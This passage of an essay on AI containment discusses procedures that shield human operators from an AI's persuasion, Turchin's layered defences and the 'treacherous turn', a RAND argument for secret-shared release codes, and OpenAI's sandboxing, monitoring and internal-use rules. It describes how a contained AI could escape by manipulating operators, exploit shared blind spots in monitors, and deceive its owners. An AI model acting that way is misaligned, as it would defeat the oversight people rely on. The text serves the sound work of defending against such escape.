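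The main drawback of two-person work is that it gives the AI another target. A second approver who never reads the conversation can check the operator without becoming one. A laboratory could extend this idea by having readers, who talk to the AI but hold no part of the release code, and two keyholders, who hold the code but see only the requested act. To get out, the AI would have to persuade a reader so thoroughly that she could persuade both keyholders, who had never seen its arguments.

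This separation also eases the conflict between rotation and vetting. The laboratory could reserve its strictest vetting for a few keyholders and rotate readers from a larger pool. The readers would still need some vetting, because they could smuggle text out.

Planted messages can test several procedures at once if the laboratory scores each procedure separately. Suppose it plants 200 manipulative messages, of which the screening model misses 40 and the operator misses 100. If they fail independently, about 20 messages should get past both. If 35 do, the model and the operator share a blind spot, and the laboratory can read those messages to find out what it is.

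### Turchin's nuclear plant

When several safeguards are used together, none of them has to be very good. Turchin modelled his plan on a nuclear power plant, where engineers expect individual defences to fail. If a chain reaction starts to grow, neutron detectors trigger cadmium rods to drop into the reactor. If the rods fail, the plant pumps in water, which also absorbs neutrons. If that fails too, the remaining defences are a concrete shell around the reactor and an exclusion zone around the plant.

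He proposed four corresponding levels of defence for an AI, with more than 50 measures between them.

| Level | In a nuclear plant | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passive safety by design | A design that fails safely |
| 2 | Monitoring of the chain reaction | Limits on ability and self-improvement, and circuit breakers that stop the AI if it turns against its owners |
| 3 | Barriers against escape | Isolation from the outside world |
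| 4 | Measures outside the plant | Ways to stop an AI that has escaped |

Protection against social manipulation is one part of the second level, so the five procedures would make up only a small share of the whole plan.

Turchin put most of his hope in catching the "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI decides to work against its owners. An AI can't hide its thoughts before it decides to hide them, so that decision might be visible to an observer who can read its reasoning. The moment might last only a millisecond, and he acknowledged that most neural networks don't have readable thoughts. The idea is more practical with current models that reason in words, but only while those words reflect what the model is doing.

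He had doubts about his own plan. He thought that many independent measures could contain a human-level AI with fairly high probability, but might not hold a superintelligence. He thought a sufficiently intelligent oracle would be unsafe to run even once, whatever the question, so the measures should prevent a contained AI from becoming superintelligent. Because he expected any confinement to fail eventually, he wanted people to use the AI only a limited number of times.

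The analogy with a nuclear plant is also incomplete because a reactor has no opponent. Its defences mostly fail by accident, and engineers can make those failures fairly independent by using different mechanisms. But a capable AI would look for whatever the defences against it have in common. As with a pair of operators, common causes of failure set a minimum risk that further layers can't reduce.

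All five procedures depend on people following rules, so a shift manager who trusts the AI could weaken them all. A lock that he can't open alone would help much more than another rule that he administers.

### The RAND argument

A more optimistic view relies on locks and codes. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers could build safeguards based on those limits. They present this as a hypothesis and don't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

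Their example is a secret message from Alice to Bob, which an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. As they assume greater powers for AIvan, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, the defenders use a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. For every possible message of that length, some key would have produced the text that AIvan intercepts. AIvan could list all the possible messages, but however intelligent it is, the text would not help it tell which one is real.

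Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a "side channel", a way round a security system instead of through it. They argue that persuasion might fail and that a failed attempt might expose the AI. They recommend requiring several people to authorise an action, and sharing secrets among them.

Some simple arithmetic shows what secret sharing can add to a two-person rule. Suppose a release code has eight digits. If one operator knows the first four and another knows the last four, an AI that wins over either of them has only 10,000 codes left to try. Instead, the laboratory can choose a random eight-digit number r and give it to one operator. If the code is c, the other operator receives

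s = (c − r) mod 100,000,000

which means that if c − r is negative, the laboratory adds 100,000,000. Either r or s alone leaves all 100 million codes equally possible. An operator who wants to give the AI the code can't, because she has no information about it.

This protects the code from one persuaded operator, but nothing in the mathematics stops two from combining their numbers and releasing the AI. Alice and Bob also have an easier task than a laboratory does, because AIvan is an eavesdropper they never have to listen to, while an operator has to read what the AI writes.

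Some of the physical safeguards have already failed against human opponents. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It probably got in on a USB drive. Shielding a room against radio signals also fails if someone inside carries out a drive.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater are right that an AI can't count on persuading anyone. The risk of detection is the stronger half of their argument, because it can limit how often a patient adversary tries. But it depends on someone recognising a failed attempt, and nothing guarantees that. Their argument supports putting release behind divided secrets and physical barriers. It is much less reassuring about the many small decisions that an operator makes without those safeguards.

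### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current defences in four layers: alignment of the model, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. All four act on the model or on what it can reach, not on the people who work with it.

The company trains its frontier models in sandboxes with restricted privileges, uses virtual machines to separate them from the underlying computers, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models then try to reach the internet, escape the security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A laboratory could also have those models try to persuade an employee to do something forbidden.

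The danger to staff may be greater once employees start using a model for their own work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November post, employees can then give it access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The safeguards mainly aim to stop models from bypassing security restrictions, leaking data or sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. Access to Slack could let a model learn things a contained AI is not supposed to know, such as who its users are, whom they trust and what they worry about.

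OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and it has a separate category for manipulation. It defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which is broad enough to include manipulating an operator. But its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to influence public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with these risks. Such monitoring would come too late to protect employees who talk to a model before release.

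The framework also covers loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. Examples include hiding flaws in software and escaping detection by monitors. The framework never discusses a model manipulating OpenAI's own staff.

Even so, OpenAI uses procedures similar to some of the five to guard against thieves and disloyal employees. It requires several people to approve certain access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It screens and trains staff, looks for unusual activity inside the company, and limits the rate of access to the weights of unreleased models. It doesn't mention limiting how long an employee may talk to a model or rotating the people who do.

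OpenAI's monitoring most closely resembles a screening model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automatic classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

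That is a good rule for a laboratory to copy, because work stops when there is doubt about an alert. An operator who likes the AI would have to show that the alert was false, and couldn't dismiss it just for being unconvincing. But in August the requirement applied to training and evaluations in which models used tools, so it wouldn't have covered a contained AI that can only talk. By November, OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings, though monitoring for data theft is different from checking whether a model flatters its operators.

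These documents describe only OpenAI's practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish their own frameworks and may treat the danger differently. A company may also have rules for its staff that it doesn't publish. California requires large developers to report regularly to a state office on the risks of using their models internally, but lets them file the reports privately. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that there was "no way to know from the outside" what the reports contain.

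### Which rules a hurried laboratory drops

Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security. Tighter security around OpenAI's research also caused significant costs and delays. After a configuration fault gave a model in training limited internet access in September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

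Nobody has published similar figures for procedures that protect operators, but a rough calculation suggests that staff time would be the largest cost. The calculation assumes that each new operator needs 80 hours of training.

| Arrangement | Staff hours for each hour of conversation |
|---|---|
| One permanent operator | About 1 |
| A permanent pair | About 2 |
| A pair replaced after 160 hours of conversation | 3 |
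| A pair replaced after 40 hours of conversation | 6 |

Approvers and log readers would add to these totals. Most of the cost in the last row is training, so a laboratory trying to save money will be tempted to lengthen the tours. A sixfold increase is still within the order of magnitude that Babcock and his co-authors allowed for medium containment, but it would be a heavy burden for a small team with few qualified people.

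Competing laboratories might well drop procedural rules before they dropped a sandbox, because removing a sandbox takes engineering work and is easy to notice. A manager can extend a session limit or postpone a rotation in one email, and the research goes faster the same day. If nothing bad happens, the decision looks correct. Microsoft, for example, began relaxing Bing's session limit within days of introducing it.

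A laboratory also can't tell whether its rivals keep the same rules. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, raised a similar problem in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report on the post, the company said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

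The pause is also evidence that laboratories sometimes give up speed for safety, despite competition. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use after it misbehaved, and an employee known online as Roon welcomed the decision even though it came "at expense to internal acceleration".

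But a pause is temporary, and a company can announce it to regulators and the public. An eleven-day pause takes up about 3% of a year. A second operator, a rota and an approval form slow down every conversation for as long as the project lasts, and few outsiders would notice if the laboratory dropped them.

OpenAI proposes shared standards so that a company that takes more precautions doesn't fall behind. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each agreed level of ability. OpenAI left open how to enforce this. For the first level, it wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model. Such criteria wouldn't by themselves require any protection for the people doing the monitoring.

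Existing American state laws don't require it either. Transformer reports that California's and New York's laws make large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for what they do. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate. An auditor could easily check a rotation schedule or a sample of session lengths. But a laboratory that promises to rotate its operators could fail its audit if it misses a date, so unless the law sets a minimum, companies may have the best chance of passing if their plans promise little.
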